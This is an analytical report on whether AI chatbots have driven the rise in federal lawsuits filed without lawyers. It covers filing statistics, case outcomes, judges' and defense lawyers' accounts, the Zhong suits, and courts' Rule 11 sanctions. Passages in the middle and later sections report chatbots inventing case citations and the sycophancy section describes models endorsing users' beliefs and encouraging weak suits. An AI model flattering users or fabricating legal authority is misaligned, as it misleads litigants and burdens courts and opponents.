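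On either measure, the earlier rise was smaller and slower. The share in the case records rose about four points over six years and then fell. From FY2022 to FY2025 it rose about three times as fast. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 but stayed below 5% from 2022 through 2025. Hard times may therefore push the share up by a few points, but there is no precedent in this history for a larger rise when unemployment is low.

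Tashea compares the 42% increase in cases with what he calls a 6% jump today, which makes the two episodes look closer than they were. The 6% figure is a change in percentage points. The number of cases rose 86% from FY2022 to FY2025.

### Petitions from immigration detention

Another possible cause is the wave of petitions from immigration detainees. Shah and Levy list these petitions, under code 463, as non-prisoner cases and class them as simple. This seems inconsistent with their statement that they removed cases under 28 U.S.C. § 2241, the general habeas corpus statute, which detainees normally use.

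Before AI, there were too few petitions from people in detention to matter much. The list shows 9,591 of them, 54.7% with a party who had no lawyer. It labels its figures annual averages, but they add up to 1.4 million cases, so they must be totals for the eight years from FY2015 to FY2022. That is about 650 pro se petitions a year. A surge in detention could make the number much larger, and chatbots would have little to do with the increase, since people in detention have far less access to them than almost anyone else who sues.

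The headline count of 41,490 cases comes from the official C-13 table, which presumably leaves out detainee petitions because the form that opens a federal civil case lists them under prisoner petitions. The Integrated Database figures are more likely to include them. Those figures contain 2,654 more pro se cases for FY2025 than C-13 does. If all of the additional cases were detainee petitions, removing them would lower the FY2025 pro se share from 19.9% to about 18.9%, leaving most of the increase. The effect on FY2026 could be much larger, but Shah and Levy could remove the problem by excluding one code.

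### How researchers could isolate AI's effect

An experiment would give the clearest answer. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closes a worker's discrimination complaint, it usually sends a notice that gives the worker 90 days to sue. Researchers could offer a random half of these workers a legal chatbot with some training in its use, then check court records to see who sued. The effect of using AI would be:

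(share who sued in the offered group − share in the other group) ÷ (share who used AI in the offered group − share in the other group)

If 12% of the offered group sued and 10% of the comparison group did, while 70% and 50% used AI, the estimated effect of AI use would be 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percentage points. The difference in lawsuits has to be divided by the difference in AI use because many workers in the comparison group would use ChatGPT anyway. The estimate assumes that the offer affects lawsuits only by increasing AI use. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,800 people in each group. The result would apply to people who use AI because of the offer, not to everyone who has started using it since 2022.

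Shah and Levy say they lack local data on chatbot use, which would be the most useful additional evidence short of an experiment. With monthly figures by county, researchers could test whether lawsuits rose earlier where people adopted chatbots earlier. They would have to account for income and education, which affect both adoption and the ability to sue. A long outage or a sudden limit on the legal help a popular chatbot gives would allow a better test, because it would reduce access without changing people's debts or grievances. If AI caused the increase, filings should fall soon afterward in the kinds of case where AI use is common and hold steady in others.

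Cohen-Sasson proposes surveys, interviews and reports from court clerks to learn how much AI use the text measure misses. The surveys could also ask plaintiffs when they decided to sue, what they used the chatbot for and what they would have done without it. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, but they can more easily recall the order of events. Their answers could distinguish plaintiffs who tried to hire a lawyer before opening ChatGPT from those who learned from it that they had a claim.

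## How AI-assisted cases end

Shah and Levy found that pro se (self-represented) cases end in much the same ways as they did before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with AI-like text fare somewhat worse than other pro se complaints. Both findings are weaker than they look because cases that end quickly make up most of the data.

### Before and after AI

Shah and Levy sorted the pro se cases that closed within 180 days of filing into four outcomes: dismissal by a judge, settlement, a clear win for the side without a lawyer, and a clear loss for that side.

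| Outcome | Share before AI | Share since | Cases per quarter before AI | Cases per quarter by spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by a judge | about 60% | 63% | about 1,200 | over 2,500 |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% | about 390 | over 900 |
| Loss | 19% | 13% | about 380 | about 520 |
| Win | under 1% | under 1% | under 20 | under 40 |

The counts of wins and losses are rough. They come from multiplying each outcome's share by the total number of closed cases, which was about 2,000 a quarter before AI and 4,000 in spring 2025.

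Shah and Levy concluded from the outcomes that the quality of pro se cases has hardly changed. They had expected easier filing to bring in weaker cases, since people would now file claims that had not been worth the effort before. The counts also support their conclusion. If the usual 2,000 cases kept ending in the usual proportions, about 510 of the 2,000 additional cases settled, or roughly 25%, which means the new litigants settled at least as often as earlier ones.

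In a response for Georgetown Law, Jason Tashea sees a possible improvement in the same figures, because losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three. Tashea doesn't credit AI with the change, but argues that if outcomes are improving, it is harder to call these litigants a burden. However, dismissals, which are usually defeats for plaintiffs too, rose by three points, so losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%.

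Some of the fall in losses may also come from a change in who the pro se party is. The figures include defendants without lawyers, whose share of pro se cases fell from 19% to 9%. If half of the defendants' cases that closed early ended in a loss, an overall loss rate of 19% implies a rate of about 12% in the remaining cases. Even if neither group's loss rate changed, the newer mix of cases would then lower the overall rate to 15%, which would account for four of the six points.

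Settlements are hard to interpret because the records don't show what anyone received. A defendant might pay a deserving plaintiff in full, or pay a small sum to avoid the legal fees of fighting a hopeless claim. AI could increase the second kind of settlement by making it easy for plaintiffs to file motions that the defendant must pay a lawyer to answer.

Vermont's immigration petitions could make up as much as half of the increase of about 510 settlements a quarter, if Shah and Levy's settlement category includes cases that applicants dropped once the agency acted. Such a withdrawal can be a complete success for applicants, who had asked only for a decision from the agency.

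The 180-day window also leaves out many of the most promising cases, since only about a third of pro se cases close in that time. A plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss will often still be in court when the window ends, so AI could be helping more people survive such motions without changing these figures.

### Complaints with AI-like text

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that people without lawyers filed in the same period, after ChatGPT's release. The main comparison covers free-form complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. It includes 406 finished cases whose complaints scored above the threshold for AI-like text and 1,911 whose complaints scored below it.

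| Outcome | AI-like text | Other complaints | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| End of case before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% | 0.002 |
| Plaintiff wins, among judgments for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% | 0.635 |

Dismissals here include cases that the plaintiff failed to pursue, cases outside the court's jurisdiction, and a catch-all category called "other dismissal". They exclude settlements and voluntary withdrawals. With samples of this size, the true gap in dismissal rates could plausibly be between 2 and 13 percentage points.

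Judges screen cases in which the plaintiff asks for a fee waiver, but this can explain only part of the earlier endings. Such plaintiffs filed 27.3% of the complaints with AI-like text and 24.4% of the others. Even if judges had ended all the additional fee-waiver cases at screening, that would explain about three points of the nine-point difference.

Of the 5,167 cases in the sample filed after ChatGPT's release, 3,924 had ended. Cohen-Sasson warns that the results therefore describe only the finished cases, not how all the cases will eventually end. A bigger problem is that unfinished cases can create a false gap between complaints with AI-like text and those without it. Complaints with AI-like text tend to be newer, because chatbot use grew throughout the period.

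Suppose that half of all cases end early in dismissal and the other half end later in some other way, whether or not the plaintiff used AI. The data include 100 ordinary complaints from 2023 and 100 from 2025, along with 20 AI-written complaints from 2023 and 80 from 2025. When the data end, all the 2023 cases have finished, but only the early dismissals from 2025 have. Dismissals then make up 100 of the 150 finished ordinary cases (67%) and 50 of the 60 finished AI-written cases (83%). AI appears to raise the dismissal rate even though it has no effect in this example.

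Only 47 of the 406 cases with AI-like text (12%) ended in a recorded judgment for one side, compared with 333 of the other 1,911 (17%). This may be because the cases with AI-like text were newer. Judgments usually take longer than dismissals, so a newer group of finished cases should have fewer of them.

Defendants won most of those judgments. They won judgments in about 11% of the cases with AI-like text and 16% of the others, whereas dismissals were more common in the cases with AI-like text. If no case was counted as both a dismissal and a judgment, plaintiffs lost about 72% of the cases with AI-like text and 70% of the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

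Errors in the text measure could instead hide a real effect. Roughly a third of the complaints above the threshold would probably have scored that high without AI. If those cases were dismissed as often as the ones below the threshold, the dismissal gap for the AI-written complaints would be about 11 points instead of 7.5. People who naturally write in this style may also bring different cases. Cohen-Sasson does not report the dismissal rate for high-scoring complaints from before ChatGPT, which would help test this.

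Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter over the same number of days, as Shah and Levy did for all pro se cases, would remove the problem of unfinished cases. Until someone does that, the higher dismissal rate is weak evidence that AI-written complaints do worse.

### Three wins out of 47

Plaintiffs whose complaints had AI-like text won 3 of 47 judgments (6.4%), compared with 28 of 333 (8.4%) for the other plaintiffs. There are too few wins to show whether AI affected the outcome. One more win would have raised the rate for complaints with AI-like text to 8.5%, above the rate for the others. The 95% interval for 3 wins in 47 runs from about 2% to 17%, so AI could have halved these plaintiffs' chances or doubled them. Law360 Pulse nevertheless listed the lower rate as one of the ways AI-drafted filings were faring worse. When Cohen-Sasson added complaints on court forms, the rates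 were 3.7% with AI-like text and 5.3% without, and the difference was still not significant.

These percentages also seem to contradict Shah and Levy, who found that people without lawyers win under 1% of the time. The two studies divide by different totals. Shah and Levy's total includes every classified ending, so all the settlements and dismissals count as cases that the litigant did not win. Cohen-Sasson divides by judgments alone:

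win rate = judgments for the plaintiff ÷ (judgments for the plaintiff + judgments for the defendant)

Dividing Cohen-Sasson's wins by all finished cases instead gives win rates of 0.7% (3 of 406) for complaints with AI-like text and 1.5% (28 of 1,911) for the others. Both are close to Shah and Levy's figure. Wins are rare in both studies, and Levy told Law360 Pulse that this leaves it "sort of unclear" whether people are getting more justice in any substantive sense.

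Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people sue and the win rate holds steady, the number of favorable judgments rises, even if the rate is low. Shah and Levy's counts suggest that this has happened with settlements, which increased by more than 500 a quarter. How many of the additional settlements are due to AI depends on how many people would have sued without it.

### Who files them

Complaints with AI-like text are more likely than others to come from names new to Cohen-Sasson's sample (79.4% compared with 70.2%). The later dates of these complaints strengthen the result. A plaintiff who sues in 2025 has had more years to appear in the sample than one who sued in 2023, so timing alone should make first-time names less common among the AI-like complaints.

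The evidence that AI is reaching the poorest litigants is much weaker. The small difference in fee waivers between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), and the share of all pro se plaintiffs with a waiver fell after ChatGPT's release.

Cohen-Sasson also estimated plaintiffs' gender from their names. Among names the software could classify with at least 80% confidence, women appeared to have filed 19.7% of the complaints with AI-like text and 15.0% of the others. Cohen-Sasson treats the difference as only suggestive because it is on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and names are an imperfect guide to gender.

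### Why polished complaints might fail

The free-form complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged cite more law than unflagged ones, and in that respect at least they look more like a lawyer's work. They also cite more than free-form complaints from before ChatGPT, which had a median of 3.98 citations per 1,000 words. A flagged complaint of 3,000 words would have about 18 citations, compared with 12 in an older one. The increase over the older complaints was larger in civil rights cases (62%) than in other statutory cases (34%). Cohen-Sasson calls the combination of more citations and more dismissals a "litigation-efficacy paradox" and offers three possible explanations.

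A chatbot can supply statutes and precedents, but *Twombly* and *Iqbal* require a complaint to allege enough facts to make its claim plausible. The chatbot has to get those facts from the plaintiff, such as what a supervisor said or when a bank sent a letter. If it doesn't ask for them, or the plaintiff doesn't think to mention them, the complaint may cite plenty of law and still fail to state a plausible claim. The study's citation measure counts references without testing whether they support the argument.

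Writing a complaint used to take enough work to discourage people with doubtful claims, an effect Cohen-Sasson calls a "friction filter" in Law360 Pulse. When a chatbot does the writing, suing takes so little effort that a person might reasonably file a claim with only a small chance of success.

Language models tend to endorse what a user already believes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot may encourage someone to pursue a case that a lawyer might call hopeless. The plaintiff then files a weak case, believing it is strong.

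All three explanations could hold at once, and Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate them. The paper proposes a different study for each: reading dismissal opinions, rating the merits of a sample of complaints, and running experiments with laypeople and chatbots.

The court opinions would show what was wrong with the complaints. Missing facts that the plaintiff could have supplied would point to poor drafting, especially if an amended complaint added them and survived. An expired deadline or a defendant with legal immunity would point to a weak case, since neither a chatbot nor a lawyer could fix that with better drafting. The existing figures slightly favor poor drafting as the explanation. "Other dismissal" accounts for 5.3 of the 7.5 points in the dismissal gap, while the difference in jurisdictional dismissals was smaller and less precise. But "other dismissal" is too broad a category to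 support much of a conclusion.

To rate the merits, lawyers would have to judge the underlying facts without seeing the complaint, because polished prose might sway them too. If they rated the disputes behind AI-written complaints as no weaker than the rest, the second and third explanations would be much less plausible.

An experiment could test whether chatbots lead people to sue by making complaints easier to draft or by giving them false confidence. Researchers could describe the same weak dispute to everyone, then randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to argue the other side's case first. Each participant would estimate the chance of winning and say whether they would sue. If sycophancy matters, people using the ordinary chatbot should be more confident and more willing to sue. The two groups should answer alike if only easier drafting matters, since both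 chatbots could write the complaint.

Shah and Levy's results count against the second and third explanations, which imply that pro se cases should be getting worse overall. But a modest decline could easily be hard to detect. Complaints with AI-like text made up about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If AI raised their dismissal rate by 7.5 points, the rate for all the finished cases would rise by only 1.3 points.

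It's also possible that AI has no effect on the outcomes. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because lawyers have already turned them down. Their complaints would then fail more often, but the same people would have sued and lost without AI. Random assignment can rule this out, as it did in the eviction experiment by Greiner and colleagues. A trial of AI help would have to follow everyone who received the offer, including those who decided not to sue. Otherwise it would miss the benefit of a chatbot that discouraged hopeless cases, and one that encouraged good but difficult cases might look harmful.

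### The Zhong lawsuits

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, has had more success than most. His son Stanley had a near-perfect SAT score, but 16 colleges rejected him before Google hired him as an engineer. They decided to sue four universities for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, and none would take the cases. He said some didn't want to fight such well-funded opponents and others feared threats.

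In early 2025 the Zhongs sued the University of California, the University of Washington, the University of Michigan and Cornell University, using complaints they had drafted with AI. According to KUOW's *AI as attorney*, Zhong used ChatGPT and Gemini to develop arguments, draft documents and check each other's work. Zhong told The College Fix that the University of California hired the international law firm WilmerHale and that the University of Washington hired a former state attorney general.

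The Washington case has gone furthest. Judge James Robart first refused the university's request to put it on hold, according to ABC7 News' *Google engineer rejected by colleges uses AI to sue UCs and others*. On 7 August 2026, he let Stanley's main claims continue under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, but dismissed several other claims. "Effectively, the judge ruled in our favor," Zhong said in Fox News' *Star student rejected by 16 colleges, hired by Google, gets legal win* (2026). The university told Fox News that it was also pleased, because the court had dismissed many of the claims and two of the three plaintiffs.

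Both descriptions are fair. Surviving a motion to dismiss is an achievement for people whom dozens of lawyers turned down, and it shows that lawyers sometimes refuse cases with enough merit to proceed. But the complaint that survived was the second amended version, and the ruling decided only that the claims could continue. No court has found that the university discriminated against Stanley. Before the ruling, Zhong told KUOW that AI was already "on par, if not better, than the top lawyers in the nation," but a partial victory at the pleading stage can't support that claim.

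The Cornell case shows how limited AI help can be when the obstacle isn't drafting. The Zhongs filed *Zhong v. Cornell University* on 22 March 2025 and paid the $405 fee, according to the docket that accompanies Bysiewicz (2025). Their co-plaintiff was Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination, an advocacy group with Nan Zhong as its president. Four days later a magistrate judge ordered the group to find a lawyer, because only individuals can represent themselves. The judge added that the father could not represent his son either. In May, after two more orders and a warning that the court might dismiss the case, Zhong asked to drop the group from the suit.

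In July 2025 a lawyer took over for the plaintiffs and filed an amended complaint. Cornell moved to dismiss it in September, and both sides had finished their briefs by mid-October. The docket still showed no ruling in July 2026. All four university suits were continuing in late August, according to Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination (2026). This was a Supreme Court brief that another lawyer filed for the group and the Zhongs in someone else's case.

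Like the typical new plaintiff, the Zhongs brought civil rights claims and, at least against Cornell, paid the filing fee. But few litigants have a software engineer's skill with AI, a record as strong as Stanley's, or the "significant personal funds" that ABC7 News reports the family has spent. The Zhongs also now have a lawyer in the Cornell suit, so it no longer tests what people can do without one. Federal records will still list the case as pro se because courts record representation at filing, so a settlement that the lawyer negotiated would appear in the statistics as one by self-represented plaintiffs.

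## What judges, litigants and opponents report

Court records show how many people sue without a lawyer and how their cases end, but not whether their filings have become easier to read, what they demand in settlement talks or what the other side pays its lawyers. Most of what is known about those things comes from people who described them to reporters, conferences or clients. Such accounts are good evidence that something happens but poor evidence of how often, because reporters look for striking cases and a judge who talks publicly about AI probably finds it more interesting than most judges do.

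### Clearer papers and invented cases

*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gets through motions drafted with AI faster than those that litigants write themselves. Magistrate judges handle much of the early work in civil cases, and some of the papers they receive from people without lawyers are handwritten and barely legible. Braswell finds the arguments easier to follow with AI, although she has to check for errors and invented cases. She also notices a change that counting docket entries or AI-written complaints would not detect. Litigants who used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently, having rehearsed with a chatbot.

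If AI makes filings quicker to read, judges may spend less time on each docket entry. But by spring 2025 the average pro se case had 38% more entries in its first six months, so the time per entry would have to fall by about 28% to keep the work per case the same. Total pro se entries per court had risen by 158%, so offsetting the increase would require a fall of about 61%. Braswell doesn't say how much time she saves, but a saving that large seems unlikely when she also has to look up the citations.

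Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of the Eastern District of New York, told an American Bar Association conference that she had seen better pleadings and "more informed responses to motions to dismiss", according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). She had also reviewed a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited cases that do not exist.

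These accounts are compatible with the finding that outcomes have barely changed, because a clear complaint makes it easier for a judge to see whether there is a valid claim.

Braswell attributes the rise in lawsuits to AI partly because she sees plaintiffs using it in their filings, but some of them might have sued anyway. She recognizes AI from its prose and its mistakes, so she will miss people who used it carefully. She uses AI to vet court documents and may be more comfortable with it than her colleagues are. Kim writes that many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, but quotes only Braswell saying so.

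Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has found chatbots less helpful in settlement talks. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked whether the number came from ChatGPT, explained why it was wrong and suggested a lower one.

A bad valuation can block a deal that would suit both sides. If the store would pay up to $40,000 and the plaintiff would have accepted $25,000, but a chatbot convinces the plaintiff that the case is worth $700,000, they can't agree until someone changes the plaintiff's mind. Settlement talks are private, so researchers can't tell how common the problem is. Settlements rose slightly as a share of the pro se cases that closed within six months, which suggests that inflated demands are not preventing many early deals. Goddard sees people who still need a judge's help to settle,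 and they may be unusually stubborn about price. Plaintiffs also overvalued their cases before chatbots existed.

### Local estimates from Minnesota and Colorado

A staff attorney in Minnesota's federal court told The New York Times that non-prisoner filings had risen by about 50% from around March 2025. That estimate measures the volume of filings, not AI use. It is useful mainly for its date, because yearly totals cannot show in which month a rise began. The rise is also steeper than the national one of 32% in non-prisoner pro se cases between FY2024 and FY2025, which excludes Northern Florida, though the two periods don't match exactly.

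Minnesota's court later received more than 1,200 petitions from immigration detainees in the first half of 2026, compared with 12 two years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026). Those petitions probably did not start the rise that the attorney noticed, because the federal government widened mandatory detention only in mid-2025, as The Gazette reports. Courts also usually count detainees' petitions with prisoner cases.

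Detention petitions account for much more of the expected growth in filings in Colorado. Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak's forecast of 7,000 civil filings in 2026, reported by Focal News, includes both detention petitions and AI-assisted suits. The Denver Gazette puts the 2025 total at just over 4,000, so he expects roughly 3,000 more. Detainees filed 105 petitions there in 2025 and 722 by 15 June 2026, with more than 150 a month since March (Cole 2026, *ICE detention cases are surging in Colorado*). At 150 a month, the 2026 total would reach about 1,700, roughly 1,600 more than in 2025. Detention would then account for a little over half of the additional cases.

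AI is unlikely to account for the other 1,400, because the court's 653 yearly non-prisoner pro se cases would have to more than triple. Varholak may have expected detention petitions to come in faster or other kinds of lawsuit to grow, or the forecast may be too high. In any case, the forecast is not a sound measure of AI's effect.

The Denver Gazette also reports that Colorado's backlog of pending civil motions recently fell to its lowest level since September 2017, even as new cases reached a record. Such figures come from federal reports that list motions pending for more than six months, so they may not show whether judges are working longer hours to keep up. Still, the decline means that Colorado's judges were deciding old motions faster than others passed the six-month mark.

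### What litigants' stories can show

Donald Sauve of Minnesota sued first without AI, then with it. His first handwritten complaint demanded $275,000 from his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge, according to TechSpot. The court dismissed it in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings, prepared with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The court dismissed that case too, according to Financial Radars' *Thanks to AI, Folks Don't Think They Need Lawyers Anymore*.

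AI changed how Sauve's papers looked and how many he could file, but not the result. His 50 extra filings are more than twice the entries an average pro se case has in its first six months, so a few litigants like him could raise a court's average considerably.

Sauve's case is poor evidence about the typical plaintiff. Gizmodo's *Random People Armed With AI and No Lawyer* points out that the Times article that made him known mostly features frivolous suits. Reporters can find plaintiffs like him through court orders in which judges criticize them. Someone whose chatbot-drafted complaint led to a modest private settlement is much harder to find and gives a reporter less to write about.

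Memorable wins can also mislead. Bloomberg Law cites a $27.5 million verdict against Dignity Health in a retaliation suit as an example of "plaintiffs or small firms" winning with AI, but that description doesn't make clear whether the plaintiff had a lawyer.

Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, says a school district removed him for complaining about how it treated female athletes. He used AI to write a motion accusing the district's lawyers of making false claims, but the motion itself cited cases that didn't exist. The lawyers asked for $7,000 to cover their time, and the judge fined him $500. The fake citations didn't show that his underlying claim was baseless, and Bloomberg Law reported that in April 2026 he was preparing for trial, a stage that only about one in 200 cases by plaintiffs without lawyers used to reach.

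Some litigants do not realize that they need to check what a chatbot tells them. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," a Las Vegas woman with her own federal suit told Reuters, as quoted by Financial Radars. Others keep filing unverified citations after a warning. Minjie Zheng, who sued two organizations that manage internet addresses, expressed some regret for his and then filed more.

### Counting fabricated citations

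By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,334 court cases worldwide involving material that AI had made up (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds are American. Vaquill, a company blog, found 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed on 10 October.

*Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) attributes about 60% of the 1,058 US cases of invented citations listed at the start of June to people without lawyers. *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* (Langan, Foss and Wells, 2025) found a similar share in a separate count of federal cases in September 2025, at 85 of 147, or 58%. People without lawyers bring only about a third of new federal civil suits, even when prisoners are included, so they are overrepresented in both counts. But lawyers were responsible for the other 40% or so of cases in each count,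 so invented citations are a substantial problem among lawyers too.

Charlotin finds cases for *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. Under his entry rules, the court must have found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes a few exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

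The number of cases in the database therefore depends on much more than how often people file invented citations:

cases listed = *F* × *n* × *w* × *c*

Here *F* is the number of cases with invented citations, *n* is the share in which someone notices them, *w* is the share of those that a judge writes about, and *c* is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. If *F* is 1,000 and *n*, *w* and *c* are 50%, 40% and 80%, the database will list 160 cases. If judges start writing about 60% of the cases in which someone notices, it will list 240, even though litigants' behavior hasn't changed.

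An error rate would be *F* divided by the number of cases in which someone used AI, but nobody knows either number. Even the decisions are hard to count completely. In early June, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached their warnings about invented citations to 889 and 797 respectively, according to UNC Law Library.

Tests of AI tools don't show how often AI errors end up in court filings either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialized legal research products. Those rates are per test question, and the number of errors a person files also depends on which tool they use, how many questions they ask, and whether they catch the errors first.

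The database gives a rough idea of how rarely courts report invented material. If people without lawyers account for 60% of its roughly 720 federal cases, they account for about 430 over three years. More than 100,000 non-prisoner pro se cases began between FY2023 and FY2025, so courts reported invented material in about four for every thousand. The comparison is loose because the 430 may include prisoners' cases and cases from FY2026, and it leaves out errors that no one caught.

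Charlotin concludes that invented citations are not a major problem, though he has built a reference checker that detects them and would have more to gain from saying the opposite. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, was more worried, and said in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the problem "just is metastasizing in size". They could both be right, because few lawsuits lead to a decision about fake citations, but judges and opposing lawyers have to check every citation since they can't tell in advance which ones are invented.

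The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert gives 117 for the fourth quarter so far. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and late November. If the quarterly figures are worldwide, like the total, at least 33 of those cases must have been decisions from earlier quarters that Charlotin found late, so the third-quarter figure may still rise.

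Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline. Jonathan Kolodziej, who defends mortgage companies at the law firm Bradley, also sees fewer invented cases. He now finds that chatbots often describe real cases in a way that doesn't quite match how his side would read them, according to Bradley's *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026). A misreading is harder to catch than an invented case, and harder to blame on AI. If errors are becoming subtler, the database's count could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

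### What opponents say it costs

Nearly all the evidence on defendants' costs comes from law firms that represent them. These firms want clients to take the problem seriously and hire them to handle it, and they often charge by the hour. For example, eDiscovery Today's *More Pro Se Filings Because of AI Means Increased Defense Costs* (2026) relays a warning to insurers from the lawyers Craig Compoli and Brian Griffin about longer pleadings and higher bills. The firms' accounts may be accurate, but the firms choose which cases to describe.

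The most specific estimate comes from Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips in Denver, who told Strom that these cases can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. She blames larger settlement demands, more motions and longer fights over evidence. Every litigator in her office has at least one case against a plaintiff without a lawyer, and she suspects most of those plaintiffs use AI.

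White's comparison doesn't isolate the cost of AI. Plaintiffs without lawyers may have been more expensive to oppose even before ChatGPT, because they make procedural mistakes that the other side has to answer. To measure how much AI adds, a firm would have to compare its bills in these cases with its bills in similar pro se cases from, say, 2019. Large firms have those records but have not published the comparison.

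Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw described at least four disability cases since mid-2025 as "all-out, scorched-earth litigations", with replies arriving within an hour of her team's filings. She argues that a lawyer working for a share of the winnings will not spend days on a motion that is likely to fail, while a plaintiff with a chatbot can produce one almost for free. Vu also thinks that few courts "aggressively manage their cases", according to Seyfarth's *National Mortgage News Quotes Minh Vu on AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026).

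Mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments and handle foreclosures, report similar trouble. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers say that recent suits contain fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Loren Coe of the firm Stinson recognizes many of the theories from earlier waves of foreclosure litigation. Some borrowers also complain to regulators, and servicers must spend time answering the regulators' inquiries even when the complaint has no merit, according to Stinson's *Coe Discusses Surge of AI-Generated Lawsuits in Mortgage Servicing* (2026).

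Kolodziej has seen a 25-page response arrive within 20 minutes of his side's motion. He calls this an extreme example, but almost nobody could write that much so fast without AI. Researchers could check this claim without a text detector, since a rise in same-day responses from people without lawyers would be evidence of AI use.

Kolodziej and Braswell disagree about whether polished writing reduces the workload. Braswell finds a clear argument quicker to deal with. Kolodziej says courts could easily reject a claim that was "chicken scratch", but one that sounds plausible and cites precedent needs a proper answer. They may disagree because of their jobs, since a judge has to work out what a confusing paper means, while a defense lawyer can just point out that it is confusing. AI could therefore save judges some time while making more work for defendants. Kolodziej adds that outcomes have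 not changed much. This is more persuasive than his complaints about cost because it gives his clients less reason to worry.

Some of the extra work comes from how defendants respond. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Borrower Litigation* advises lenders to expect more motions and to move promptly to strike papers from companies that appear without a lawyer. Such motions may shorten a case, but the judge has to rule on each one.

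### The $212,704 request

Zheng sued ICANN, which oversees the internet's address system, and Verisign, which runs the registry for .com, because they would not let him register one- and two-character domain names. A judge dismissed the case in September 2025, and Verisign submitted a rare itemized bill, asking for $212,704.20 in legal fees. Strom said the request covered time spent looking up fake citations and responding to bad-faith litigation.

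In *Zheng v. ICANN* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Central District of California, Verisign's lawyers claimed 184.2 hours. They spent 108.3 of those preparing the fee request itself, 52.2 responding to Zheng's attempt to overturn the judgment, and about 24 on the three other filings in the request. The judge considered both the hours and the lawyers' rates, which ran from $1,021.50 to $1,714.50 an hour, too high. The judge found that $132,258.75 would have been reasonable and ordered Zheng to pay half of that because he had no lawyer.

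The bill covers only part of the cost of the lawsuit, since Verisign asked for fees on only five filings. It also doesn't measure the cost of AI. The judge's main concern was the invented citations, and two filings alone contained dozens of them. But Zheng also made the same rejected argument about delivery of the complaint in at least 13 submissions, sought a default judgment before he had served either defendant, and refused to confer with their lawyers. A person could do all of that without AI, though it would take longer.

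Verisign's lawyers also told the court that Zheng had recruited five other people to sue and explained how AI could help prepare the documents. His wife and another man have since filed similar suits. That account comes from his opponents, but it resembles how immigration applicants shared instructions for suing in Vermont. Zheng has appealed with a 456-page opening brief. Strom reports that most of those pages are motions Zheng had already filed in the lower court.

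## How courts have responded

Minjie Zheng and Oscar Brownfield both cited cases that don't exist, but one federal judge ordered Zheng to pay about $66,000 of his opponent's legal fees, while another fined Brownfield $500. Judges can differ this much because they mostly rely on rules that predate chatbots and let judges set the size of the penalty. Courts have also regulated AI in filings, limited what particular people may file, and ruled on who may see a litigant's chatbot conversations. These measures target bad filings and a few persistent litigants, so they do little to reduce the number of new lawsuits.

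### Rule 11 and fabricated citations

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper that goes to the court. If a party has no lawyer, the party must sign. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes four things:

- The filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law.
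- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after discovery.
- Its denials of the other side's facts are justified too.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) confirmed in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that judges can sanction both lawyers and self-represented litigants under this rule.

An invented case fails the second test. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes a New York judge who sanctioned a law firm that had used ChatGPT: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". A litigant who sincerely trusted a chatbot can still break the rule, because courts usually ask whether they made a reasonable inquiry, and anyone can search for a case on a free website. But what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of a layperson than of a lawyer.

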